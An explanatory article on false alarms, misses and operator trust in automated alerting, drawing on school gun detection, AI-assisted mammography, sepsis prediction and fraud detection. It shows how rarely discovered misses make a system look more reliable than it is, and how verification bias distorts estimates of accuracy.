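# Why false alarms are noticed and misses are not: unequal feedback and trust in automated alerting

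## False alarms, misses and what an operator can observe

An automated alerting system monitors a process and gives a signal when it detects an event that calls for action. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in cockpits, and programs that scan security camera footage for guns. In most such systems, a person, called the operator, decides how to respond to an alert and how closely to watch the process when there is none.

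The system can give an alert when the event is absent (a false alarm) or fail to give one when the event is present (a miss). An operator who responds to a false alarm normally finds out immediately that nothing was wrong. A miss gives the operator nothing to respond to, so they may discover it late or never.

Gun-detection software from the Virginia company Omnilert produced a false alarm at one American high school and a miss at another. On the evening of October 20, 2025, it flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland as possibly armed. According to the Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) timeline, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 safety staff had checked the image and cancelled the alert. The principal, who by the district's account did not know of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. Police arrived with guns drawn at 7:23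 and found a bag of chips. Staff checking the image and officers checking the student had separately exposed the error that same evening.

The miss came nine months earlier, when a 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's system was running but gave no alert, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The company told Undark that the gun never came into view of the cameras running detection.

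Omnilert did not accept that its system had malfunctioned in either case. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* quotes its spokesperson as saying that the system had "operated as designed" at Kenwood, and the company pointed to camera coverage at Antioch. It may be right about the software both times. Whatever the cause, for the people who depend on the system, Kenwood was a false alarm because there was no gun, and Antioch was a miss because the system sent no alert when there was one.

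### The four outcomes and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for this kind of problem. It sorts every case into one of four outcomes by whether the event was present and whether the system gave an alert. The two correct outcomes are a hit, which is an alert when the event is present, and a correct rejection, which is no alert when the event is absent. The two errors are the false alarm and the miss.

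Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe the usual model of an alerting system. The system reduces what it measures to a single number, such as a score for how much an object resembles a gun. Real events tend to score higher than harmless cases, but the two distributions overlap, so a middling score could come from either. The system's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The designer picks a threshold, and the system alerts whenever the score exceeds it.

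Lowering the threshold alerts the operator to more real events, but also to more harmless cases that happen to score high. With sensitivity fixed, the designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better sensor or algorithm.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments in which student pilots did a tracking task on a screen while an imperfect alert warned them of aircraft on a conflicting course. Each condition had 80 aircraft, 46 of them real conflicts. With a neutral threshold, the simple on-off alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the threshold, which cut misses to 4 but raised false alarms to 16, leaving the total at 20 errors.

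A school can make the same trade by changing a scanner's sensitivity setting. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Evolv, a maker of AI-based entrance scanners, over its advertising, and Evolv settled. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 the scanners failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was brought into a school and used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity setting, that is, lowered the threshold, and got a false-alarm rate of 50%. The FTC did not say in its announcement what the 50% is a share of. In signal detection theory, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, but people often use the phrase to mean the share of alerts that are false, which can be a very different number.

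### Why designers set the threshold low

Douer and Meyer give the formula for the best threshold. It applies to a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the observed score is if the event is present than if it is absent:

best threshold = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

Here p is the base rate, the share of cases in which the event is present. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is than a correct rejection, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is than a hit.

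If the base rate is 2%, the first factor is 0.98 / 0.02, or 49. If both errors are equally harmful, the system should alert only when the score is at least 49 times as likely to come from a real event as from a harmless case. If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold drops to 0.049, and the system should alert even when the score is twenty times as likely to come from a harmless case.

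Safety engineers mostly believe that misses are worse than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe describe low alert thresholds as typical and attribute them to this belief. Omnilert defended its product on the same grounds after the Kenwood students sued, telling WMAR-2 News that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*).

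The argument is sound within its assumptions, but one of them is weak. The designer has to assign a fixed value to the harm from a false alarm, usually that of one wasted response. Wickens and Colcombe warn that designers do not always realise that a high rate of false alarms may lead operators to ignore alerts, including true ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. If the effect is strong, each false alarm also makes later hits less useful, and a threshold calculated to be optimal is too low in practice.

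### Two systems with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical example, systems A and B have each processed 10,000 cases, of which 200 contained a real event, so the base rate is 2%. System A is false-alarm-prone, meaning most of its errors are false alarms, while System B is miss-prone, meaning most of its errors are misses.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 190 | 110 |
| Misses | 10 | 90 |
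| False alarms | 90 | 10 |
| Correct rejections | 9,710 | 9,790 |
| Accuracy | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% | 9,900 / 10,000 = 99% |
| Hit rate | 190 / 200 = 95% | 110 / 200 = 55% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 190 / 280 = 67.9% | 110 / 120 = 91.7% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | 9,710 / 9,720 = 99.90% | 9,790 / 9,880 = 99.09% |

The hit rate is the share of real events that trigger an alert. The PPV is the share of alerts that are correct, and the NPV is the share of silences that are correct.

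Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a system that never raised an alarm would score 98% by being right about all 9,800 harmless cases. A and B make 100 errors each, but A is the more sensitive detector. In the standard model, its sensitivity is about 4.0 and B's is about 3.2, so they are not the same detector set at two thresholds. Replacing B with A gives 80 fewer misses and 80 more false alarms, so A is the better choice whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

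B misses a real event in one of every 110 silences, and A in one of every 972, so B's silence is nearly nine times as likely to be wrong. The two NPVs still look almost identical because events are rare.

Rarity also explains how a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) points out that a falling base rate lowers the PPV and raises the NPV, even though the system has not changed. If System A had a tenth as many real events, 20 in 10,000, its PPV would fall from 68% to about 17%. In their laboratory experiments, Manzey and colleagues changed only the base rate, and the PPV rose from 0.1 to 0.9 while the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

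The gun-detection software in Baltimore County is at the extreme end of this range. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported an inspector general's findings that the district's 9,500 cameras had produced thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The PPV may be somewhat higher than that share, since an alert on an officer's own pistol would be correct but need no call. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each camera gives a false alarm about once every 800 days on average. That rate is remarkably low, but false alarms still far outnumber true alerts because students with visible guns are even rarer.

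### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on a system in two ways. Compliance means acting on an alert as though the event were present, and reliance means taking no precaution while the system is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer based his analysis of warning systems on this distinction and argued that compliance should follow the positive predictive value (PPV) and reliance should follow the negative predictive value (NPV).

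A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds what the precaution costs. That probability is the PPV once an alert has sounded and 1 − NPV while the system is silent. The decision after an alert therefore does not depend on how often the system's silences are wrong, and the decision during silence does not depend on how often its alerts are right.

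Suppose an inspection costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 500. When System A is silent, inspecting prevents an average loss of about half a unit, which is less than the inspection costs, so it isn't worth doing. When B is silent, inspecting prevents an average loss of about 4.6 units, so the operator should keep inspecting. B's alerts, however, are more reliable than A's. If the response to an alert is an evacuation that costs three quarters of the loss it averts, evacuating is worthwhile only when the PPV is above 75%. The operator should then act on B's alerts but not A's.

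Many operators also have their own evidence, such as a radar picture or a view of the room. Douer and Meyer account for this by replacing the base rate in the threshold formula with the PPV after an alarm, or 1 − NPV after silence. If both errors are equally costly, an operator without an alerting system should require evidence that favours an event by 49 to 1 before declaring one. The required ratio rises to 109 to 1 after silence from System B and 971 to 1 after silence from System A. Reliance in this sense is rational, but it means that the operator of a trusted system should disregard a good deal of evidence that something is wrong.

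Operators do not always behave as described above, which is how they ought to behave with full knowledge of the system. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, the 2001 experiment from which Meyer first drew the distinction between compliance and reliance, participants adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Trust is also an attitude, while compliance and reliance are behaviours an observer can count. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews cases in which people reported high trust but switched to manual control, and others in which people under heavy workload relied on automation they said they distrusted.

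Manzey and colleagues assume that operators can form a roughly accurate picture of the PPV and NPV from experience, though not of the hit rate. This seems reasonable for the PPV, since every alert prompts the operator to check, and checking often settles whether the alert was true. The NPV is much harder to learn from experience, because System B's operator would have to find out what happened in 9,880 cases where the system gave no reason to check.

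### Observability, salience and severity

Discussions of this problem often fail to distinguish three properties of an error. Observability is whether the operator can learn of the error at all, salience is how strongly an observable error draws attention, and severity is how much harm the error does. Wickens and Colcombe, for example, say that dependence on automation may vary with how "salient or obvious" its errors are, a phrase that covers both salience and observability.

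The school cases differ in whether the error was observable, striking or harmful. When safety staff in Baltimore County cancel a routine alert, they observe a false alarm that is neither striking nor harmful. The Kenwood alert was just as observable to the staff who cancelled it, but it was also striking and harmful because it ended with teenagers held at gunpoint. At Antioch, the miss was observable because the event was so severe. If the same student had kept the gun in his bag all day and taken it home, the system would still have missed it, but the miss would have caused no harm and nobody would have known about it.

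Each of these properties could explain why operators trust System A less than System B, if they do. Operators may learn of more of A's errors, find those errors more irritating, or lose more time to them. The remedies also differ. A softer tone makes a false alarm less salient without making it less observable. Auditing cases where no alarm sounded makes misses observable, but it does not undo the harm they have already done.

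Suppose the operator of System A learns of nearly all its 90 false alarms, while the operator of System B learns of only a few of its 90 misses. Both systems have made 100 errors, but the false alarms are much easier to observe than the misses. How does that difference affect each operator's trust, and the checking that might have revealed more of the misses?

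## How false alarms and misses come to light

When a system misses an event, no alert prompts anyone to investigate. The operator learns of the miss only if the event leaves a trace, someone notices it, and someone then connects it with the missing alert. Any of these steps can fail. An intruder who copies a file and leaves the original in place may leave no trace. A missed tumour can take two years to grow large enough to feel. A doctor who recognises sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may treat the patient without asking why the software gave no warning.

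Some misses are lost at each step, and these losses compound. Suppose 60 of System B's 90 misses leave a trace, someone notices 30 of the traces, and in 10 of those cases someone checks what the system did at the time. The discovery rate, meaning the share of errors of one kind that the operator eventually learns of and recognises as the system's, is then 10 / 90, or 11%. These figures are invented, but real ones exist for some of the steps, mostly in medicine, where patients come back and hospitals keep records.

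### Cancers found between screening rounds

An interval cancer is a cancer found after a clear screening mammogram and before the next one is due. In most screening programmes, a pair of radiologists has raised the alarm rather than software, but their errors are discovered in the same way as software's.

Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, traced cancers among 55,010 women who attended one British screening site between 2017 and 2020. Screening found 463 cancers. Another 260 were interval cancers, found a median of 728 days after a clear mammogram in a programme that invites women every three years. Almost all of these came to light because the woman had symptoms. A woman recalled on a false alarm has further images and perhaps a biopsy, and usually learns within weeks that she does not have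 cancer.

Not all of the 260 were misses. Reviewers re-examined the screening images of the invasive cancers and saw nothing suspicious in 87% of them. In 12% they saw signs in hindsight, and in one case the cancer was obvious. When an image shows nothing, the tumour may have started growing after the screen, in which case the clear result was correct, or it may have been hidden by dense breast tissue. Of the cancers with no visible sign, 72% were in dense breasts, compared with 41% of those that reviewers could see in hindsight. Researchers also link density to how fast tumours grow, so the difference cannot be used to work out how many tumours were hidden. But tissue that hid a tumour from the original readers would also hide it from the reviewers, so some real misses must remain unconfirmed.

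Other reviews found a higher share of visible misses. The British government's *Interval cancers explained infographic* gives 20 in every 100: 13 with subtle changes and 7 that most readers would have detected. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 potential misses among 119 Swiss cases, or 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists judged 8 of 46 cases to be plain false negatives and another 10 to show slight but significant signs, so the share is 17% or 39%, depending on whether the second group is counted. The results vary partly because the samples are small and partly because the reviews depend on judgement, since a reviewer who knows that a woman had cancer will look harder at a faint shadow than the original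 reader did.

Some misses are never counted. If the readers overlook a slow-growing tumour and the next screening round finds it three years later, the programme records a screen-detected cancer, which counts as a success. The misses that surface quickly seem to be more dangerous. Of the interval cancers that appeared within a year, 23% were at an early stage, compared with 49% in the second year and 43% in the third, although Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues had no stage data for over a third of the first-year cases.

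In England, the clinic that diagnoses the cancer learns of it before the screening unit does. According to *Process for disclosing audit and duty of candour*, an official flowchart, the clinic gives the woman her diagnosis and a flyer offering a review of her earlier images. Clinic staff must not start a discussion of those images until the screening unit has reviewed the case. If the review finds a serious enough failure, the unit writes to her and offers to share the outcome. Women whose images show only subtle changes get the findings if they ask. The official pathway in *Breast screening* (2024) ends with the case unclassifiable if no diagnostic mammograms are available for comparison.

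So an English screening unit learns about many of its misses, but late. A radiologist told about every reviewed case would typically hear about a mammogram from two years earlier, and would have read thousands of others since. Nearly all clear results are never contradicted. In the infographic, 992 of every 1,000 screens are clear, and interval cancers follow 3 of those.

American rules require less. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires mammography facilities to follow up all positive mammograms, but a cancer after a negative mammogram leads to a review only if the facility learns of it. If a woman goes to a different hospital with a lump, the facility may never find out. Since September 2024, facilities have also had to calculate three performance measures, but they can do so without knowing about any cancers they missed. *About Outcomes and Interpreting Physicians*, a guide by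 the software vendor I-O Trak based on answers from the FDA's hotline, lists the measures as positive predictive value (PPV), cancer detection rate and recall rate.

### Radiologists working with AI

Misses by software that helps radiologists read mammograms can come to light in a second way, when the radiologist sees the cancer anyway. The data in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) make it possible to count how often this happens. Radiologists at Johns Hopkins read 24,427 screening mammograms with Transpara, a program that gives each examination a risk score and marks suspicious spots. The researchers then followed the women's records and found 205 cancers.

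Transpara failed to mark 30 of the 205. In 15 of those cases, the radiologist still recalled the woman, and the cancer was confirmed soon enough to count as detected at screening. In the other 15, the radiologist also gave a clear result. Radiologists' own reading thus revealed half of the program's known misses, and it would continue to do so only as long as they kept searching the parts of the image the program left unmarked.

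The radiologists missed 18 cancers, including three that the program had marked. The missed cancers took a median of 239 days to emerge. Eight women had a lump that they or a doctor could feel, nine had an MRI scan because they were at high risk, and one had a chest scan that happened to show the tumour. So half of the misses were found by a second screening test that women at ordinary risk do not routinely get. The researchers counted a mammogram as correctly negative if a year passed without a diagnosis, so a missed tumour that took longer than that to emerge would not be among the 18.

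A miss can also be recorded as a hit. Transpara gave 188 of the 205 cancers an intermediate or elevated score, a hit rate of 92%, but in 13 of those 188 it had not marked the cancer itself. For seven of the cancers that the radiologist missed, the mark was on a different part of the breast. These cases count as hits when each examination is scored as a whole, even though the program would not have shown a radiologist where to look.

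When an AI system gives each examination a risk score, whether it missed a cancer depends partly on the threshold the screening programme sets. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports scores from ten Norwegian breast centres. Of the interval cancers, 38% had scored in the top 10% at the earlier screen, but only 8% in the top 1%. Alerting on one examination in ten would therefore have led to far fewer misses than alerting on one in a hundred, although the researchers did not check whether the AI had marked the right place.

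Comparing the misses of two screening methods takes years. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which the AI sorted mammograms for one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. The last women joined in December 2022, and the researchers then had to wait up to two years for interval cancers to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

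The results established that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin, but the difference in interval cancers was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.41). The AI group did have a significantly higher hit rate, 80.5% against 73.8%. No radiologist could have noticed the gap in interval cancers from experience. If a radiologist read 5,000 mammograms a year, about eight would be followed by interval cancers with one method and nine with the other, and the radiologist would hear about them months or years later, if at all.

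### Sepsis alerts and the patient record

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model after Epic Systems released it in 2018. Experience with the model suggests that staff don't reliably notice when an alerting system misses sepsis, even though sepsis develops within hours or days and the patient is usually still in the hospital when it does.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published an evaluation of the model. They reviewed the records of 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and identified 2,552 with sepsis. The model had missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It had also alerted on 18% of all hospitalisations, which means roughly 6,000 false alarms. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute later summarised the evaluation, saying the model was less effective than the hospital's doctors had originally thought.

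That remark is only a line in a press summary, but it fits what one would expect. Septic patients become visibly ill, and doctors recognise many of them without help from software. The doctor then has a patient to treat and no reason to check whether an alert went out. The event and its trace are both in plain view, but nobody connects them with the missing alert. Researchers made that connection about two years later, when they compared the scores with the records.

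Even then, people can disagree about what the model missed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but used a definition of sepsis based on billing codes that he considered imprecise. The definition also affects which alerts count as false alarms, so auditors at two hospitals could classify the same alert differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the PPV was 11.4% under one standard definition, 6.8% under another and 5.9% under a third.

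Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems and found that it beat the first version at every site. They set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

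The other 40% were misses by design, but the count also left out two groups of patients. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. This removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to test the model on cases it can handle, but a patient who gets no alert is missed whatever the reason. If the excluded patients were counted as misses, the share of all septic patients caught in time at the University of Michigan, where the exclusion was largest, would fall from 60% to about 42%.

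Patients whose sepsis nobody treated are also absent from the sepsis cases. The researchers identified suspected infections from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, as the standard definition recommends. If the model gave no alert and the doctors also overlooked the infection, there were no orders, and the patient was counted as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The misses with the worst consequences are therefore the most likely to count as correct rejections.

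Most hospitals have no figures of their own. Wong and colleagues say health systems commonly install such tools without first validating them on their own patients, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. A hospital cannot safely rely on another's results, because the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Even a published rate for the right hospital does not show the doctor on duty which patients the model missed last month.

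### Fraud and intrusion

A bank that blocks a suspicious card payment can ask the customer whether they made it. When the bank's software lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank has to wait for the customer to read a statement and dispute the charge. The payment stays in the records as an ordinary purchase until then, or permanently if the customer never notices it. Anyone who uses those records to evaluate the software will count the miss as a correct decision to allow the payment, and training the next version on them will teach it to treat similar payments as normal.

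Missed network intrusions are even harder to discover, because the intruder tries not to leave a trace. A security analyst who investigates an alert can often establish that it was false, for example because a colleague's backup job triggered it. If an intrusion triggers no alert, the company may learn of it only when its data turn up for sale or someone outside the company reports it. Medical researchers can find missed cancers by re-examining the old mammograms of patients who were diagnosed later. Fraud and intrusion detection often have no equivalent of that later diagnosis, so a system's hit rate covers only the events that somebody discovered.

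Even when a miss is discovered, the analyst who was on shift is unlikely to hear about it. A disputed payment goes to the bank's claims department, and a break-in may go to outside investigators. Unless someone arranges to report back, an analyst who saw no alert will have no reason to think anything went wrong.

### Who gets the blame for a miss

Even when everyone knows about a miss, people may not count it against the system, because they can attribute it to something else. After the Antioch shooting, Omnilert pointed to camera coverage as the reason. A screening unit may conclude that a tumour had not yet developed at the time of screening, which is often true.

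Operators can also be too hard on the system, as Douer and Meyer (2020) found in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. Thirty students played a quality-control worker who decided whether an item was defective from the height of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed an alert system's classification of the item. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate system and 100 with a poor one, while another student sat behind and watched. The researchers designed the task so that the students and the poor system were equally bad at telling defective items from intact ones.

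Afterwards the students rated how well the system and the person could each tell the items apart, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had done the task gave themselves an average of 4.3 and the poor system about 3.7, a small but statistically significant difference, even though the two were equally good at telling the items apart. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students took the system's errors as evidence of what it was like, and were more forgiving of their own. The students correctly rated the accurate system well above themselves.

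This counts against any claim that operators generally blame misses on other causes. But the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, while they still remembered the system's verdict, so they did not have to discover a miss or work out what the system had done. They also gave one overall rating to a system that made both kinds of error, so the result does not show whether they blamed it more for misses or for false alarms. It suggests that operators are unlikely to excuse the system once they know of a miss and what the system did, but it does not show how often they know both.

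People who were not operating the system may judge differently. Watching students who saw the poor system first rated it at 5.0 and the person at 4.4, but this difference could have been chance (p = 0.17). Those who saw the accurate system first rated the poor one below the person, as the operators did. Douer and Meyer cite stronger evidence from their earlier work on a factory control room, where managers held the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

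Even an obvious miss can be blamed mainly on a person. If a partly automated car fails to react to an obstacle, the driver finds out about a second later. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked members of the public who was responsible for such crashes. Respondents mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash.

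In three studies with 628 participants, reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that people blamed whichever had broken a norm, the machine or the person, and that the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. There was no general tendency to favour machines or people. This may explain why the operator is so often blamed for a miss. The operator's job is usually to keep watching in case the system fails, so after almost any miss an investigator can find something the operator should have seen. People may then think less about why there was no alert.

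After the same miss, an operator could therefore decide that the system is unreliable while the manager decides that the operator was careless. If the manager writes the incident report, the next operator to read it will not learn that the system missed anything.

### False alarms that nobody can confirm

Operators also cannot always tell that an alert was false, because the better a precaution works, the less evidence it leaves that it was needed. A driver who brakes at a collision warning and hits nothing may have avoided a crash or may have braked for a shadow, and sees an empty road in both cases.

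Sepsis alerts have the same problem, and it can distort the records in both directions. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may then meet the formal criteria for sepsis, and the false alarm counts as a hit. If an alert leads to antibiotics that stop a real infection before it affects any organ, the patient never meets the criteria, and the alert counts as a false alarm even though it was one of the most useful the model could give.

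Wong and colleagues say that alerts may have changed what doctors ordered and so made the model look more accurate. They point out that the rate of sepsis at the four sites did not change when the new model was introduced, and that the sites had already been using alerts from the old one. This makes a large distortion less likely but does not rule one out, because the old model's alerts could also have influenced orders, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel in the overall rate.

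An operator can also dismiss a true alert as false. This happened with the three cancers at Johns Hopkins that Transpara marked and the radiologist did not act on. Until the diagnosis came months later, the radiologist could reasonably regard those marks as false alarms. Such cases make a system look worse than it is, but here they were very rare. Transpara also gave intermediate or elevated scores to about 9,250 women who turned out not to have cancer, so the radiologists were right to think that most of its warnings were false.

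## How unequal discovery distorts a reliability estimate

An operator who hears of few misses can badly misjudge a system without making any mistake in arithmetic. Suppose the operator keeps a tally of the errors they know about and counts every other case as a success. Let a be the discovery rate of false alarms and b the discovery rate of misses. The tally then gives:

visible errors = a × false alarms + b × misses

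perceived hit rate = hits / (hits + b × misses)

perceived NPV = 1 − (b × misses) / silences

The formula for the hit rate holds when the operator recognises every false alarm (a = 1). If the operator mistook any false alarms for hits, the perceived hit rate would be even higher.

If operators discover every false alarm (a = 1) but only a tenth of misses (b = 0.1), System A's operator knows of 91 errors (90 false alarms and 1 miss) and System B's operator knows of 19 (10 false alarms and 9 misses), although each system made 100. B's perceived hit rate is 110 / 119, or 92.4%, but its true hit rate is 55%. B's perceived NPV is 99.91%, about the same as A's true NPV of 99.90%.

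The estimate of B's NPV has changed by less than one percentage point, but that is enough to reverse a decision. In the earlier inspection example, inspecting while B is silent costs one unit and prevents an average loss of about 4.6. An operator who knows of only nine misses would estimate that loss at 0.46 and stop inspecting.

B's operator also underestimates how common events are, because they know of only 119 of the 200. Undiscovered misses can hide even a total failure. A device that never sounded would miss all 200 events, but at the same discovery rate its operator would learn of only 20 errors, far fewer than with A. Only an operator who knew the base rate would recognize the failure from the lack of hits. Others would know of 20 events in 10,000 cases and might conclude that there was little to detect.

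The table shows how these figures change with b when the operator recognises every false alarm.

| Discovery rate of misses (b) | Visible errors, A | Visible errors, B | Visible errors, silent device | Perceived hit rate, B | Perceived NPV, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 55.0% | 99.09% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 55 | 100 | 71.0% | 99.54% |
| 0.2 | 92 | 28 | 40 | 85.9% | 99.82% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 19 | 20 | 92.4% | 99.91% |
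| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The silent device shows fewer errors than A once b falls below about 0.47, and fewer than B once b falls below about 0.09.

### When the worse system looks better

A and B make the same number of errors, but B makes more misses and fewer false alarms. If operators discover a larger share of false alarms than of misses, they will count fewer errors for B, and B will look better. Whether that leads to a bad choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

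Suppose system A produces 90 false alarms and 10 misses, system B produces 10 false alarms and 90 misses, and a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm. A's errors then do 90 + 10k units of harm and B's do 10 + 90k, so A is better whenever k is above 1. If the operator discovers a fraction a of the false alarms and b of the misses, the known harm is 90a + 10bk for A and 10a + 90bk for B, and A looks better only when k is above a / b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a miss has to be more than ten times as harmful as a false alarm for A to look better. At k = 5, for example, A's errors do 140 units of harm and B's do 460, but the discovered errors account for 95 units for A and 55 for B.

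An operator who compared hit rates would still choose correctly here. A's perceived hit rate is 99.5% and B's is 92.4%, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 7, but A still ranks higher. The order would reverse only if the operator discovered A's misses about 16 times as readily as B's.

Designers can make the same mistake when they set the threshold. A designer who minimises the harm from known errors in effect multiplies the harm of a miss by b and the harm of a false alarm by a, so the formula gives a threshold a / b times the correct one. If every false alarm but only a tenth of misses are discovered, the threshold of 49 from the earlier example becomes 490, and the system will miss more events.

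### Misses that surface late

Even if the operator eventually learns of every miss, a delay distorts the estimate in the meantime. Suppose System B handles its 10,000 cases over a year, its 90 misses are spread evenly, and the operator learns of each one six months later. At month 6, the system has missed 45 events and the operator knows of none, so the perceived hit rate is 100%. At month 12, the operator knows of 45 of the 90 misses and would estimate the hit rate at 110 / 155, or 71%.

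If the system keeps running at the same rate, the operator will know of 135 of the 180 misses at month 24 and will estimate the hit rate at 62%, fairly close to the true 55%. In general, with a delay of D months, the discovery rate after t months is 1 − D / t once t exceeds D, so the distortion fades with time, unlike the distortion from misses that nobody ever finds.

The distortion fades only while the system stays the same, however. After a software update, six months pass before any of the new version's misses surface. During that time, an operator who assigns each miss to the right version will think the new one misses nothing. An operator who doesn't will blame it for the old version's misses. In the British screening data, half of the interval cancers took longer than 728 days to appear. If a programme replaced its reading software every two years, then by the time it replaced each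 version it would have learned of well under half of the interval cancers that followed that version's clear results.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias and have studied it for decades. To evaluate a test, they compare its results with those of a more definitive examination, called the reference standard, such as a biopsy. If patients who test positive are more likely to have the biopsy, the researchers will find most of the test's false alarms and few of its misses.

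*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. If researchers use only the patients who had a biopsy, the hit rate is 50 / 55, or 91%, and the specificity (the share of healthy patients with a normal scan) is 35 / 60, or 58%.

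Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983, which assumes that among patients with the same scan result, those without a biopsy have cancer as often as those with one. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The corrected hit rate is therefore 67 / 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The scan had seemed to catch nearly every cancer while raising many false alarms, but by the corrected estimate it misses over 40% of cancers and raises few false alarms.

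*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that leaving out unchecked patients makes the hit rate look too high and the specificity too low. An operator who instead counts unchecked cases as successes would overestimate both measures for the scan, putting each at about 94% for the same 500 patients.

Corrections can also be large in real studies. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a paper on a needle test for breast cancer, the Begg and Greenes method lowered the estimated hit rate from 97% to 86%.

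The correction is valid only if the test result alone determines who gets checked, apart from chance. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that when this is true, the PPV and NPV among the checked patients are already unbiased. But doctors also order biopsies because of a family history or a symptom. Newer methods can allow for such reasons if someone recorded them. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether unrecorded reasons also played a part, so they can only test how much their estimates would change if such reasons did.

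System B shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose checks of its silences found nine misses. If someone picked 988 of the 9,880 silences at random, nine misses imply about 90 in total, and the corrected hit rate is 55%, which is right. If operators instead checked 100 silences because something looked wrong, the same calculation implies 889 misses and a hit rate of 11%. Anyone who knew there were only about 200 events would see that 889 is impossible, but a smaller error would be hard to spot. An operator who assumed the nine were the only misses would get a hit rate of 92.4%.

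Even when the assumption holds, a correction based on few known misses is unstable. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected hit rate would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% received the reference standard. They measured the test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and set the true value at 0.75. Over 2,000 runs, the corrected estimate averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 0.577, barely better than guessing, to 0.860.

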